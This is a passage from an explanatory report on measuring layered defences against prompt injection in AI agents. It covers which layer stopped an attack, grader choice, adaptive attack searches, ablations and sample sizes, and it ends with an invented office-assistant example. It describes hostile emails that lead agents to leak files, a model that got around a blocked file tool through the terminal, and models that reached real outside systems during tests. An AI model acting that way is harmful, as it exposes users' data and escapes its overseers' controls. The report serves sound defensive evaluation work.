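Developers of layered defences can reply that most of these problems come from careless assembly rather than from using several layers. A paraphraser doesn't need to rewrite the user's trusted request, and a marker doesn't belong inside a file identifier.

The repairs partly support this. When Chen and colleagues made the four-layer stack track the source of each cleaned piece of text, benign utility rose from 5.0% to 35.0%, and still none of the 240 fixed attacks succeeded. The TDR rose from zero to 12.5% as the agent began to act again. But 35.0% is less than half the undefended agent's utility, and the researchers did not report tailored attacks on the repaired version.

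In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences for an agent's long-term memory together and detected no loss of accuracy on ordinary conversations. Their combined token overhead was 4.5%, the sum of their individual overheads. However, two of the four never blocked anything in the test, so they had little opportunity to interfere. An earlier build had a fault of the kind the developers describe. The way the defences wrapped around one another cut one of them off from the memory store, and that defence failed on every question until Bhowmik fixed the fault.

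To see whether repairs carry over to new combinations, Chen and colleagues condensed what they had learned into 11 rules, such as keeping the user's original request and protecting identifiers from rewriting. They then had Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, repair six two-layer stacks that had played no part in writing the rules:

| What Codex had to work from | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack |
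|---|---|---|
| No repair | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| The defences' source code | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Source code and earlier repair cases | 91.7% | 78.8% |
| Source code and the 11 rules | 100.0% | 87.2% |

The rules clearly helped. Without them, Codex sometimes damaged a working stack. One stack completed every ordinary task before repair but only 71.4% after Codex repaired it from the source code alone. With the rules, Codex raised ordinary task completion for Spotlighting combined with the PIGuard filter from 0% to 100%.

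This test used only eight ordinary tasks per stack, and no stack had more than two layers, so it does not show that the rules would fix a four-layer stack. It is also weak evidence about security, because no attack succeeded in the scored runs even before the repairs. The test therefore could not have shown whether a repair restored the agent's work by weakening a defence.

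## Finding out which layer stopped an attack

An attack success rate counts the hostile mails that worked but doesn't show why the others failed. The office assistant's model may have ignored the white line, or the address rule may have blocked its attempt to send the salary file. Both count as failed attacks, but the difference matters when someone replaces the model or relaxes the rule.

Suppose the employer sends 1,000 hostile mails to each of two profiles, and 20 succeed against each:

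| | Strong model, loose address rule | Weak model, tight address rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model | 960 | 500 |
| Blocked by the rule | 20 | 480 |
| Succeeded | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Would succeed without the rule | 40 (4%) | 500 (50%) |
| Would succeed with a new model that refuses only 30% | 350 (35%) | 28 (2.8%) |

The last row is calculated by assuming that each rule keeps blocking the same share of the attempts that reach it, half for the loose rule and 96% for the tight one. Switching to the cheaper new model would hardly affect one profile but make the other much less secure, although both had a 2% attack success rate in testing.

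Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a real case of this with chat models that accept images. They wrote 100 harmful requests into pictures and put different filters in front of the model InternVL3-8B. All 100 responses were refusals with a filter that reads images, and 91 were with a text-only filter. The two systems look about equally safe by refusal count, but different layers stopped the attacks. The image-reading filter produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its system. The text-only filter never received the pictures, so the model made all 91 refusals itself.

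Another model, Pixtral-12B, refuses such requests much less often. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, 2% with the image-reading filter, 59% with one text-only filter, and 61% with another.

Zhang and colleagues separated the filters' refusals from the model's with almost no extra work. A filter returns a fixed sentence when it blocks a request, so they counted exact matches to that sentence and attributed the other refusals to the model. Grading can easily lose this distinction. *ClawGuard* (2026), which tests a defence for agents' tool calls, uses the same explicit-refusal label when the agent refuses and when the defence blocks a call.

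### Recording the traffic between agent and model

An attack on an agent can stop at several places, and the agent's final answer often doesn't show which layer stopped it. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) therefore placed a relay between each agent and its model to record everything that passed in either direction, including any warnings that the agent's software added to the text. Neither the agent nor the attacker can alter this recording.

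Han tested three agents (hermes, openclaw and Claude Code) with five models from Chinese developers, making 15 combinations. Another agent sent the attacks as tasks over the A2A (Agent-to-Agent) protocol to try to obtain decoy files. Han ran each of three attack scripts 20 times against each combination, for a total of 900 runs. These make up most of the 1,000-case corpus, and follow-up tests appear to supply the rest.

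Each run falls into one of four classes:

| Class | What happened | What decided the outcome | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | The model | 451 (50.1%) |
| B | The model did some of the harmful work, then abandoned it | The model | 124 (13.8%) |
| C | The model went along with all of it, but the agent's software blocked it | The agent's software | 82 (9.1%) |
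| D | The attack succeeded | Neither | 243 (27.0%) |

The conversation usually shows whether the model refused or the attack succeeded. Recorded traffic is generally needed to tell class B, where the model gave up, from class C, where the software intervened. The ordinary attack success rate is the share of attacks in class D, which is 27.0%. The software had a chance to stop the 325 attacks in classes C and D, and it stopped a quarter of them.

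### Results by agent and model

Han's published rates imply these counts for each agent, over 300 runs:

| Agent | Refused by the model (A) | Abandoned or blocked (B and C) | Succeeded (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hermes | 208 (69.3%) | 56 (18.7%) | 36 (12.0%) |
| openclaw | 105 (35.0%) | 123 (41.0%) | 72 (24.0%) |
| Claude Code | 138 (46.0%) | 27 (9.0%) | 135 (45.0%) |

The models refused less often in openclaw than in Claude Code, but attacks succeeded about half as often in openclaw. Once a model had started on an attack, the attack succeeded 37% of the time in openclaw, 39% in hermes and 83% in Claude Code. So hermes did better than openclaw almost entirely because its models refused more often. Claude Code did worse than both mainly because little stopped an attack after it had begun.

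The clearest case involves one attack script and the model Kimi-K2.7-Code. The script succeeded in 35% of runs in hermes, 100% in Claude Code and 0% in openclaw. But the model went along with the attack at least partly in all 20 openclaw runs. Han attributes the difference to openclaw's software, though the model could have abandoned the attack itself in some runs (class B). Anyone who concluded from the 0% that Kimi resists this attack would still be wrong, and might relax the restriction that was stopping it.

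Only one combination, openclaw with GLM-5.3, stopped all three scripts in every run. None of the 60 attacks succeeded, but even for these scripts the true success rate could be nearly 5%.

Some software blocks failed because the model found another route. For example, when hermes's file tool refused a write, the model made the same change through the terminal. If the attack then succeeds, the run goes into class D, which doesn't show that a layer had blocked an earlier attempt. Someone trying to repair the profile would need a log of every block as well as the final outcome.

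These percentages depend heavily on the attacks. Han tuned the scripts to spread outcomes across the four classes, which suits a test of the method, so the 27% does not estimate how often a real attacker would succeed. The scripts also followed a fixed procedure regardless of what the agent said. The 45% does not describe Claude Code with a Claude model. Han ran version 2.1.90, which predates the version that made auto mode the default.

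### Choosing the grader

The recordings were too long for people to read in full, so Han had an agent grade them. To choose the grader, Han drew two runs from each of the 45 combinations of script, agent and model, had people classify these 90 runs, and compared the answers of six candidates with the human answers. Each candidate ran inside Claude Code with a different model and graded every run twice.

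The comparison used accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the grader and people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned classes at random, using each class as often as they actually did. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

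The winning grader, DeepSeek-Flash, was right on 94.4% of runs in the first round and 93.3% in the second, with an average κ of about 0.90. Kimi matched it on both overall measures and did slightly worse only on class A. In the main experiment the grader judged every run twice, and people settled the 94 cases in which its two verdicts differed or it could not decide.

DeepSeek-Flash identified every successful attack in the sample, so its errors were all in the other three classes. That is good for measuring attack success rates but less reassuring for identifying which layer stopped an attack. If the sample resembled the full set, it contained only about eight class C runs, very few for testing how accurately the grader identifies attacks stopped by the agent's software. Han also notes that the line between classes B and C is not strict.

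Partial compliance is hard to grade in other studies too. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) graded 14,560 runs of another agent with both fixed rules and a language model. The two methods gave similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial success (2.0% and 7.3%).

### When a label causes the refusal

The same five models refused twice as often in hermes as in openclaw. The recorded traffic suggests this is because hermes adds a notice to each message from another agent, telling the model to treat it as untrusted and not to follow instructions embedded in it. Openclaw's notice gives only the message's origin, and Claude Code adds no notice.

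Han tested the effect of such labels in hermes on three kinds of content, with 20 runs per condition:

| Content | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Message from another agent | 60% of attacks succeeded | 0% |
| Description of a tool | 95% | 0% |
| Memory contaminated by an earlier attack | 35% | 0% |

The model refused in every run that included a warning. These effects are large, even for 20 runs, but the attacks did not adapt to the defence. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack often succeeded despite a similar reminder. A warning that makes the model refuse every unaudited tool could also stop it from using tools the office manager needs.

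The result shows a weakness in the four classes. They record which part of the system made the decision, but another part may have caused it. A refusal prompted by hermes's label goes into class A, which is for decisions made by the model, although the label belongs to the agent's software. An employer who moved the same model to an agent without the label could lose many of those refusals.

Class A also combines models that recognise an attack with models that don't act on it for other reasons. Of the runs that Ying and colleagues graded by fixed rules, 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal, and in another 21.6% the hostile text reached the model but had no measurable effect. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) classified failed attempts to make an agent use a resource on an attacker's behalf. Safety refusals accounted for 50.7% of the failures on GPT-5.5 but only 4.8% on Gemini-3.5-Flash, where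 the agent usually never used the resource. A model that overlooks an instruction may follow a clearer version of it, so the employer has less reason to rely on this than on a refusal.

### Attacks that never reach the model

Han ran all three agents without sorting callers into permission tiers, so any caller with a valid login could send any task. Han left tiers out to study which layer stopped an attack without also testing a permission scheme. A task rejected at login never reaches the model, so it fits none of the four classes.

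That sensibly kept the experiment simple, but an employer comparing tiers needs to count these rejections. Suppose the caterer has an ordering agent that can send tasks to the office assistant. Tier one accepts any task from that agent, while tier three accepts only questions about deliveries and rejects a request for staff files before it reaches the model. Tier two's mail filter and tier three's cleaner also act before the model. An exercise on tiers therefore needs a fifth class, "stopped before the model", with a note of which layer stopped the attack.

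Leaving this class out would distort the results. Suppose 100 hostile emails reach tier two. The filter withholds 50, the model refuses 30, the judge blocks 12 and 8 succeed. If the testers put the withheld emails in class A, the model appears to have refused 80% of the attacks, although it refused 60% of those it read. If they leave the withheld emails out of the total, the attack success rate rises from 8% to 16%.

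Testers also have to check that a layer actually stopped the attack. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark whose software had failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attack texts but still counted each one as a trial. Such runs are void, so no layer should get credit for them. Shaw's own test software stops with an error if it can't place the attack text, and records which layer, if any, blocked each tool call.

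For the office assistant, the full record might look like this:

| Outcome | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Void | The hostile line was in a file the task never opened | None |
| Stopped before the model | The filter withheld the mail | Filter |
| Refused or ignored | The model copied the price and did nothing else | Model, perhaps helped by the markers |
| Begun and abandoned | The model opened the salary file but did not send it | Model |
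| Blocked | The model tried to send the file, and the address rule refused | Address rule |
| Succeeded | The file reached the thief | None |

It is hard to tell when a removed tool stopped an attack. If a profile has no tool for sending messages, the model may never try to send one, and the run looks like a refusal. The record should therefore list the available tools. Chen and colleagues logged these in *DefenseComposer*, along with the text at each stage and the calls the agent proposed and executed. A recording of only the exchanges between agent and model would show that an email was missing but not which layer removed it.

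### Different layers need different evidence

Counting blocked attacks is not the best way to examine every part of a profile. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe a red-teaming framework from Tencent called AI-Infra-Guard, which matches the kind of evidence to the part of the system under attack:

| Part of the system | Evidence needed | Example for the office assistant |
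|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A matched signature | The mail server runs a version with a known flaw |
| Tools and their connections | An understanding of the code | The address rule checks the "To" field but not copies |
| The agent's behaviour | A response drawn out by interaction | A hostile mail gets the assistant to reveal a file |
| The model | A rate measured over many attempts | The model follows 3% of hidden instructions |

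They advise using the method that takes the least effort to produce the necessary evidence. For the address rule, reading the code could reveal the unprotected copy field in minutes, while a thousand hostile emails might never use it. Reading code can't show whether the model will refuse an attack, so the testers have to measure how often it does.

Behaviour and rates can't be fully separated, however. Han found that the same model, given the same text, refused in some runs and complied in others. Measuring how much of the protection comes from the model therefore requires repeated runs. AI-Infra-Guard's behavioural tests can't measure this because they stop checking for a type of flaw once they have confirmed one instance.

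### What the first block hides

Even a perfect record shows only which layer acted. When tier two's filter withholds an email, the record doesn't show whether the model would have ignored it or the judge would have blocked the resulting call. Early layers therefore tend to get credit for stopping attacks that later layers might also have stopped.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a text filter blocked 28 to 30 of 100 attacks when it read them in the disguised form an attacker would send, and the models refused another 34 to 44. The experimenters then let the filter read the plain request behind each disguise, which no real filter could do. It blocked 98, and the models' refusals fell to about one. The filter's share of all refusals rose from 41–45% to 99%. The models refused fewer attacks because only two reached them, not because the models had become weaker.

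The employer could make a serious mistake by treating such a share as a measure of what each layer is worth, because other layers might have stopped the same attacks. *ALDR* (2011) raised this problem for conventional security products. Han's data include 451 refusals but don't show how many of those attacks the agents' software would have blocked. Finding out requires removing layers one at a time and repeating the attacks.

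## Designing an exercise that compares security profiles

The employer can test the choice between tiers two and three on a copy of the office assistant. The exercise has to let the employer compare what layer analysis predicts for each tier with what happens when someone attacks it. The employer has to make most of the design decisions before anyone sends a hostile email.

### A prediction in writing

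An analyst first writes down and dates a prediction of how often attacks will succeed against each tier, with the reasons for it. Without this record, almost any result can seem to confirm what people already believed.

Suppose a small pilot suggests that 30% of hostile mails succeed against the assistant with no added defences. From vendors' figures, the analyst expects the markers to let through 80% of those attacks, the mail filter 20%, the judge 10% and the cleaner 50%. The judge never sees a false answer given to the office manager. In tier three, the address rule and the sandbox should rule out both ways of getting the salaries to an outsider. The product rule then gives these predictions:

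| What the hostile mail asks for | Tier one | Tier two | Tier three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the salary file to an outside address | 24% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Paste the salaries into a sheet the caterer can open | 24% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Tell the office manager a false price | 24% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Average | 24% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The analyst should also record the highest success rate expected for tier two. If the filter catches nothing that the judge misses, 2.4% of attempts to extract the salaries should succeed. A rate well above that would mean that the judge performs worse on these attacks than its vendor claims, or that the layers interfere with each other.

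The employer writes down a decision rule at the same time. It might choose tier three only if that tier cuts the success rate of fixed attacks by at least two percentage points and the agent still completes at least 65% of ordinary tasks. If the employer waits until it has seen the results, it will be tempted to pick whichever threshold suits them.

A hobbyist's experiment shows the value of writing down a prediction before testing. Eric (2026), in *第二週回顧* ("Second-week review"), predicted that persuasion over three turns would work best against a small summarising program, then attacked it in ten ways, five times each. Persuasion failed all five times, while framing the request as a hypothetical succeeded three times out of five. Five runs per technique are far too few to rank the techniques, but the results clearly contradicted the prediction.

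### What the thief wants, knows and can reach

Each of the three goals in the table needs a fixed share of the test, because the mix affects the overall success rate. Equal shares are a reasonable start if nobody knows what real attackers want, provided the testers also report the results for each goal separately.

The choice of goals can matter more than the choice of model. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests in *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when they only had to make the agent give a particular answer, but 7.90% of the time when they had to make it change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. An exercise without the false-price goal, which requires only an answer, could make every tier look much safer than it is.

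The attacker's access in the exercise should match what a stranger could really do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test that allowed injections only in places an arbitrary malicious actor could reasonably reach. For an AI office assistant, an injection could go in the body of an email, an attachment or a shared file that an outside caterer can edit, but not in the office manager's request or the staff directory.

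The test software needs to enforce the same limits on an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes how one was trained, warns that such an attacker can cheat by editing parts of a run that a real adversary could not touch. Such a success would count against the tier even though no real adversary could repeat it.

The testers also have to decide what the attacker knows. For the main comparison, the attacker could know from published research what kinds of layers exist, and learn after each email only whether it worked. An engineer who has read the configuration can look for holes in a separate test. If the success rate includes the holes the engineer finds, the tier with better documentation may appear less secure.

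### An undefended arm and the same tasks throughout

An arm is one configuration in the comparison. The undefended arm has the same model and tools as tier one but no markers, filter or other added layer. The model's training remains because the employer can't remove it. If 2% of attacks succeed against tier three, its defences have made a large difference if the undefended arm's rate is 30%, but very little if it is 3%.

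When Meta tested its LlamaFirewall defences on AgentDojo, a classifier and an auditing model together cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat. Without the 17.6% baseline, readers couldn't tell whether the lower rate was due to a strong defence or a weak set of attacks.

The testers should run the undefended configuration twice, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found that repeated searches against a bare model succeed on somewhat different requests. The gap between the two runs shows how much results can differ when no layer has changed.

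Every arm gets the same tasks, files and hostile goals. Eric reran all ten attacks together because earlier tests had used different tasks and success conditions. The tasks include some that tier three forbids, such as writing back to the caterer, because leaving them out would hide the main drawback of choosing tier three.

### Fixed attacks and fresh searches

A matched comparison sends the same fixed set of attack emails to tier two and tier three, so differences in wording cannot explain a difference in outcome. The employer might prepare 200 scenarios, each with a task, an attacker's goal and a place for the hostile text. Writing three hostile texts for each scenario would give 600 runs per arm.

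How those texts were developed can bias the comparison. Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models, so the *Beam* report advises caution when comparing its results across models. Similarly, if the testers refined their mails against tier two, it would look worse than it should, because the mails would already be tailored to get past its filter. Developing the mails against the undefended arm favours neither tier, although those mails will probably be weak against both.

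The testers therefore also run a fresh adaptive search against each tier. Each search uses the same starting texts, attacker model, feedback and attempt limit, say 20 attempts on each of 60 scenarios. Any human help must also have the same limit for both tiers.

Each tier needs more than one search, because the result of a search depends on chance. *Divide and Inject* (2026) repeated two adaptive methods three times each against four models, using the same 81 combinations of task and goal. The standard deviation between repeats was 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points for one method and 1.9 to 5.8 for the other. A three-point gap between two single searches could therefore easily be due to chance. Three searches per tier, each starting from scratch, would show how much the result varies.

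The testers should then replay each successful attack text several times, since some will have worked only by chance. Replaying them against the undefended arm also shows whether one tier received weaker attacks.

### Counting distinct attacks

A search for attacks may find hundreds that work but are all versions of one trick. *PIPETTE*, published in November 2026, examined this by running two automated red-teaming tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the combinations and found 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282.

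The researchers then trained the model to resist each collection of attacks and tested it with three attack methods not used in training. Across two models and two ways of training, PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups. After reinforcement learning, for example, the best of the three methods succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% of the time against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. These results suggest that a larger number of successful attacks does not necessarily mean that more weaknesses have been found.

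The evidence for that result is limited. Each percentage comes from 40 test cases, so the large gap is 19 successes against 11. In the other three set-ups, the gap was only one or two cases, and in one of them it favoured PISmith. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

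The evidence of repetition is more direct. A language model described how each successful injection redirected the agent, for example by claiming the user's task was already finished. The researchers reduced these descriptions to a set of basic strategies and had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the set explained attacks from a different source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down. A version that rewarded new strategies reached about 0.60. Both tools had incentives for variety, but these measured wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Because both tools repeated themselves, repetition alone may not explain why the agent trained on PISmith's collection was weaker.

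If 400 successful attack emails all claim that the office manager's request is complete, the employer has one weakness to repair. The exercise can use the unit from *ASPIRE* (2026), which counts each combination of consequence, injection method and environment once, however many attacks exploit it. For example, a salary file sent out (consequence) because of a fake note from accounts (injection method) in an email (environment) would be one entry. The person who sorts the successful attacks should not know which tier each one came from.

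*AutoPI* (2026) takes two precautions when measuring the variety of attacks. Before measuring how different two injections are, it replaces the goal, names and addresses with placeholders, so that a new account number isn't counted as a new technique. It also compares attackers at an equal number of successes, because a longer list of successful injections usually contains more techniques.

Suppose attackers succeed 40 times against tier two, using five techniques 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2 times, and eight times against tier three, using four techniques. Eight successes drawn at random from tier two would include about 3.5 techniques on average. Tier three's successes are therefore slightly more varied than a tier-two sample of the same size, and further testing would probably find other techniques that work against tier three.

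The technique count also depends on how finely people label the techniques. On one benchmark in *AutoPI*, injections from a rival attacker, PIMiner, averaged 5.2 technique labels each, while AutoPI's averaged 1.6. Counts are easier to compare when each successful attack gets one main label. The success rate is still needed, because one technique that works on every email is worse than five that rarely work.

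### Removing one layer at a time

To measure what a particular layer adds, the testers switch it off, leave everything else unchanged and repeat the fixed attacks. The totals for each tier do not show this, so without this step the employer may pay for a redundant layer or relax one that matters.

Tier two has three layers that the employer can remove (markers, filter and judge). Tier three has six, not counting human approval. A script can accept and log every approval request, and the employer can then estimate how many its own staff would refuse.

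In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) presents an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time, based on a study of 14 models. Salbego is founder and chief executive of ClawSecure, which sells security for AI agents. If only the model changes and the attack success rate moves by more than chance would explain, the change of model is the likely cause. If the filter changes too, the tester can't tell which change made the difference.

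But the answer applies only to the settings that stayed fixed. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed without the filter or the cleaner, 10% succeed with either one, and 9% succeed with both. Adding the filter to the bare assistant halves the success rate, while removing it from the pair raises the rate by only one percentage point. Neither measurement alone shows that the two layers mostly catch the same attacks. The effect of a model also depends on the agent it runs in, as Han's results for Kimi showed, so a ranking of 14 models inside one agent might not hold in another.

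Adaptive attacks complicate the method further because the attack text changes whenever the security profile changes, so testers can hold only the attacker's starting point and budget constant.

Testing every combination of layers would reveal all the interactions, but the number of runs grows quickly. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 120 test cases, five models and three scaffolds (the software around the model). Running every case once in every pairing of model and scaffold would take 1,800 runs. Tier three's six removable layers alone allow 64 combinations. A sensible compromise is to remove each layer singly, add each one singly to the undefended arm if money allows, and test together the pairs that layer analysis suggests may interact. The markers and the cleaner are an obvious pair to test, since a cleaner can delete markers.

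### Ordinary work and scoring

Each arm also has to do ordinary work with no attack, or an assistant that has stopped functioning will score well. The tasks should resemble what staff ask for, including loose requests such as "do whatever the caterer's mail asks". Detecting a fall in completed tasks from 75% to 65% takes about 330 independent runs per arm. The employer might run 150 tasks twice each.

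Where possible, a program should score both kinds of run by comparing the outgoing mail, the shared sheets and the budget after each run with what should be there. The invented salary file can contain figures that appear nowhere else, so they are easy to find if the assistant pastes them somewhere unexpected.

Matching words in the assistant's reply is much less reliable. In one of Eric's runs, the reply contained the exact string that signalled a successful attack, but only because the model quoted it while refusing. When the assistant tells the office manager a false price, no file changes, so the program has to compare the price in the answer with the true one, and a person should check the doubtful cases. The testers also record where each failed attack stopped, using the outcome classes for void runs, blocks and refusals.

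### Pinned versions and clean repeats

The exercise has to use the same exact versions of the assistant's model, the judge, the agent software, the attacker's model and the grader throughout, with every filter setting unchanged. Yang found that a judge's miss rate can change sharply between model versions. If a vendor updated the judge after the tier two runs, testers could mistake any resulting improvement for an effect of tier three.

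Some vendors change a model without changing its name. The testers can guard against this by running the tests for all tiers in random order, instead of finishing one tier before starting the next, and by repeating a small set of attacks every day. If the daily results shift suddenly, the testers need to find out why before they continue.

Because a model's response to the same mail can vary, the testers repeat each run, starting every time with a fresh context, fresh memory and restored files. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) shows why the fresh start matters. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 mails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none got it to reveal a secret file. But when the assistant processed mails in batches, a few obvious attacks made it suspicious of everything that followed. After about 500 mails, it wrote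 in its memory that this was probably a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval then gave each mail a fresh context. The assistant also had instructions not to reply to mail, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that has to reply.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the true success rates are 5% for tier two and 2% for tier three. The employer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and only a 5% chance of declaring a difference if the tiers are equally secure (the 5% level). The number of independent runs needed for each tier is roughly

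*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and level. For 5% and 2%, the formula gives 585, and a slightly more exact version gives 588, so the employer needs about 590 runs per tier. Smaller rates require many more:

| True success rates | Independent runs per tier |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 5% and 2% | 590 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 |
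| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |

Pairing, or sending the same mails to both tiers, can lower the number needed. The comparison then depends only on mails that succeed against one tier and fail against the other. About 260 pairs are enough if every mail that beats tier three also beats tier two, and about 350 if 0.5% of mails beat only tier three. If success against one tier is unrelated to success against the other, the employer still needs about 590 pairs.

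More runs are needed when runs share a task or an attack, because they partly repeat the same information. Some tasks are evidently easy to attack whatever the model. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks beat Claude Sonnet 5 on about 314 of 1,024 tasks, and on 284 of those tasks they also beat all six other models, although the attacker had worked on each model separately.

With ten runs per scenario, the required number of runs rises from 590 to about 1,120 if the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.1, and to about 3,250 if it is 0.5. New scenarios are therefore usually a better use of money than more repeats. The attack texts also need to vary, because 600 emails built from six templates may be closer to six independent attacks than to 600.

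The employer's plan has three different texts for each of 200 scenarios. If results from the same scenario correlate at 0.2, the 600 runs give about as much information as 430 independent runs. With pairing, that is probably enough to distinguish an attack success rate of 5% from one of 2%, but not 2% from 1%. To calculate the margin of error, the testers can draw 200 scenarios at random with replacement, keep all the runs from each, recompute the difference between tiers, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of those differences forms the 95% confidence interval.

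Saving money by doing fewer runs in the arms with one layer removed could hide the whole effect of a layer. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen and colleagues calculate that no successful attacks in 40 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 8.8%.

The full plan has 13 configurations, with the undefended one run twice against the fixed attacks. This requires 8,400 fixed attack runs and 3,900 ordinary ones. Three searches against each of the four main arms add 14,400 runs, for a total of nearly 27,000. Irarrázaval paid a little over $500 for 6,000 emails. At that price, model use would cost somewhat more than $2,000, though tasks with many tool calls would cost more, and so would the staff time.

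### Keeping the attacks inside the exercise

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

The employer should block outside traffic in the network itself. Before the first run, someone should try to reach an outside address through each of the assistant's tools. The attacker's model should be confined in the same way. All the staff, salaries and caterers should be invented. When the security company Forcepoint tested a mail summariser, it used synthetic data and a throwaway Microsoft account, and set its success criteria in advance. A private mail server is also wise, because Google suspended the account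 of Irarrázaval's assistant and recovering it took three days.

### A specimen result

All the figures in this table are invented. The analyst calculated the predictions for fixed attacks but guessed for an adaptive search, because layer analysis gives no rate for one.

| Invented results for the office assistant | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, no defence | 30% | 28.0% and 26.5% (two runs of 600) |
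| Fixed attacks, tier one | 24% | 25.0% (150 of 600) |
| Fixed attacks, tier two | 1.9% | 5.0% (30 of 600) |
| Fixed attacks, tier three | 0.8% | 2.0% (12 of 600) |
| Fixed attacks, tier three without the address rule | 0.9% | 2.3% (14 of 600) |
| Fixed attacks, tier three without the cleaner | 1.6% | 2.8% (17 of 600) |
| Scenarios breached within 20 adaptive attempts, tier two | 15% | 43% (searches: 38%, 43%, 48%) |
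| Scenarios breached within 20 adaptive attempts, tier three | 5% | 23% (searches: 20%, 22%, 28%) |
| Distinct attacks among 42 adaptive successes | No prediction | Tier two: 9; tier three: 5 |
| Benign utility, no defence | 85% | 84% (252 of 300) |
| Benign utility, tier two | 80% | 78% (234 of 300) |
| Benign utility, tier three | 70% | 51% (153 of 300) |
| Benign utility, tier three without the cleaner | 70% | 68% (204 of 300) |

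**No defence.** The pilot's estimate was about right. The two runs differ by 1.5 points, although nothing changed between them.

The tier-one markers were supposed to stop a fifth of the attacks. The attack success rate fell from about 27% to 25%, which is hardly larger than the difference between the undefended runs, so there is little sign that the markers help.

At tier two, more than twice as many attacks succeeded as the analyst predicted. Suppose tier one let through 50 attacks for each goal. Of the 100 that tried to get the salaries out, 12 also beat tier two. The judge should miss 10% on its own, so the filter apparently added little against these attacks. Of the 50 false prices, 18 got through, so the filter missed 36% of them rather than the expected 20%.

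All 12 successful attacks against tier three involved false prices, as expected from the coverage grid. Twenty-two emails succeeded only against tier two, and four succeeded only against tier three. After allowing for shared scenarios, tier three's attack success rate is between about one and five percentage points lower than tier two's. The analyst's estimates of both rates were too low, but the ratio between them was nearly correct, partly by luck.

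Only two more attacks succeeded without the address rule. This is a poor reason to drop the rule, because the fixed mails weren't written to get past the filter and the judge. An adaptive search with the rule switched off would be a fairer test.

**Without the cleaner.** Five more attacks succeeded, a difference that could be chance.

Both tiers did much worse against the adaptive searches than the analyst had guessed. All three searches against tier three breached fewer scenarios than any search against tier two, so tier three is probably harder to beat. With 60 scenarios, though, the true gap could be well below 20 points. Nine of the 42 successful attacks on tier three sent the salary file to the caterer through the summer party's mailing list. The analyst had predicted no successes for that goal, assuming that the staff directory contained only staff.

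Those nine successes count as one distinct attack, and removing the caterer from the list stops all nine. The other four distinct attacks for tier three involve false prices, which no rule in either tier forbids.

Tier two reduced benign utility about as much as expected. Tier three should have lost only the tenth of tasks that require messaging an outsider, but it lost 27 points compared with tier two. Some attacks on tier three may have failed because the assistant could no longer do much, so the testers should recalculate that tier's attack success rate using only tasks the assistant can complete when it isn't under attack.

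Removing the cleaner restored 17 of those points. Tier three as designed fails the rule the employer wrote down, because it completes only 51% of ordinary tasks. Without the cleaner, it meets both conditions, since its attack success rate is 2.2 points lower than tier two's and it completes 68% of tasks. But the employer picked that version after seeing the results, and nobody has run an adaptive search against it. It needs to be tested on new scenarios before it replaces tier two.
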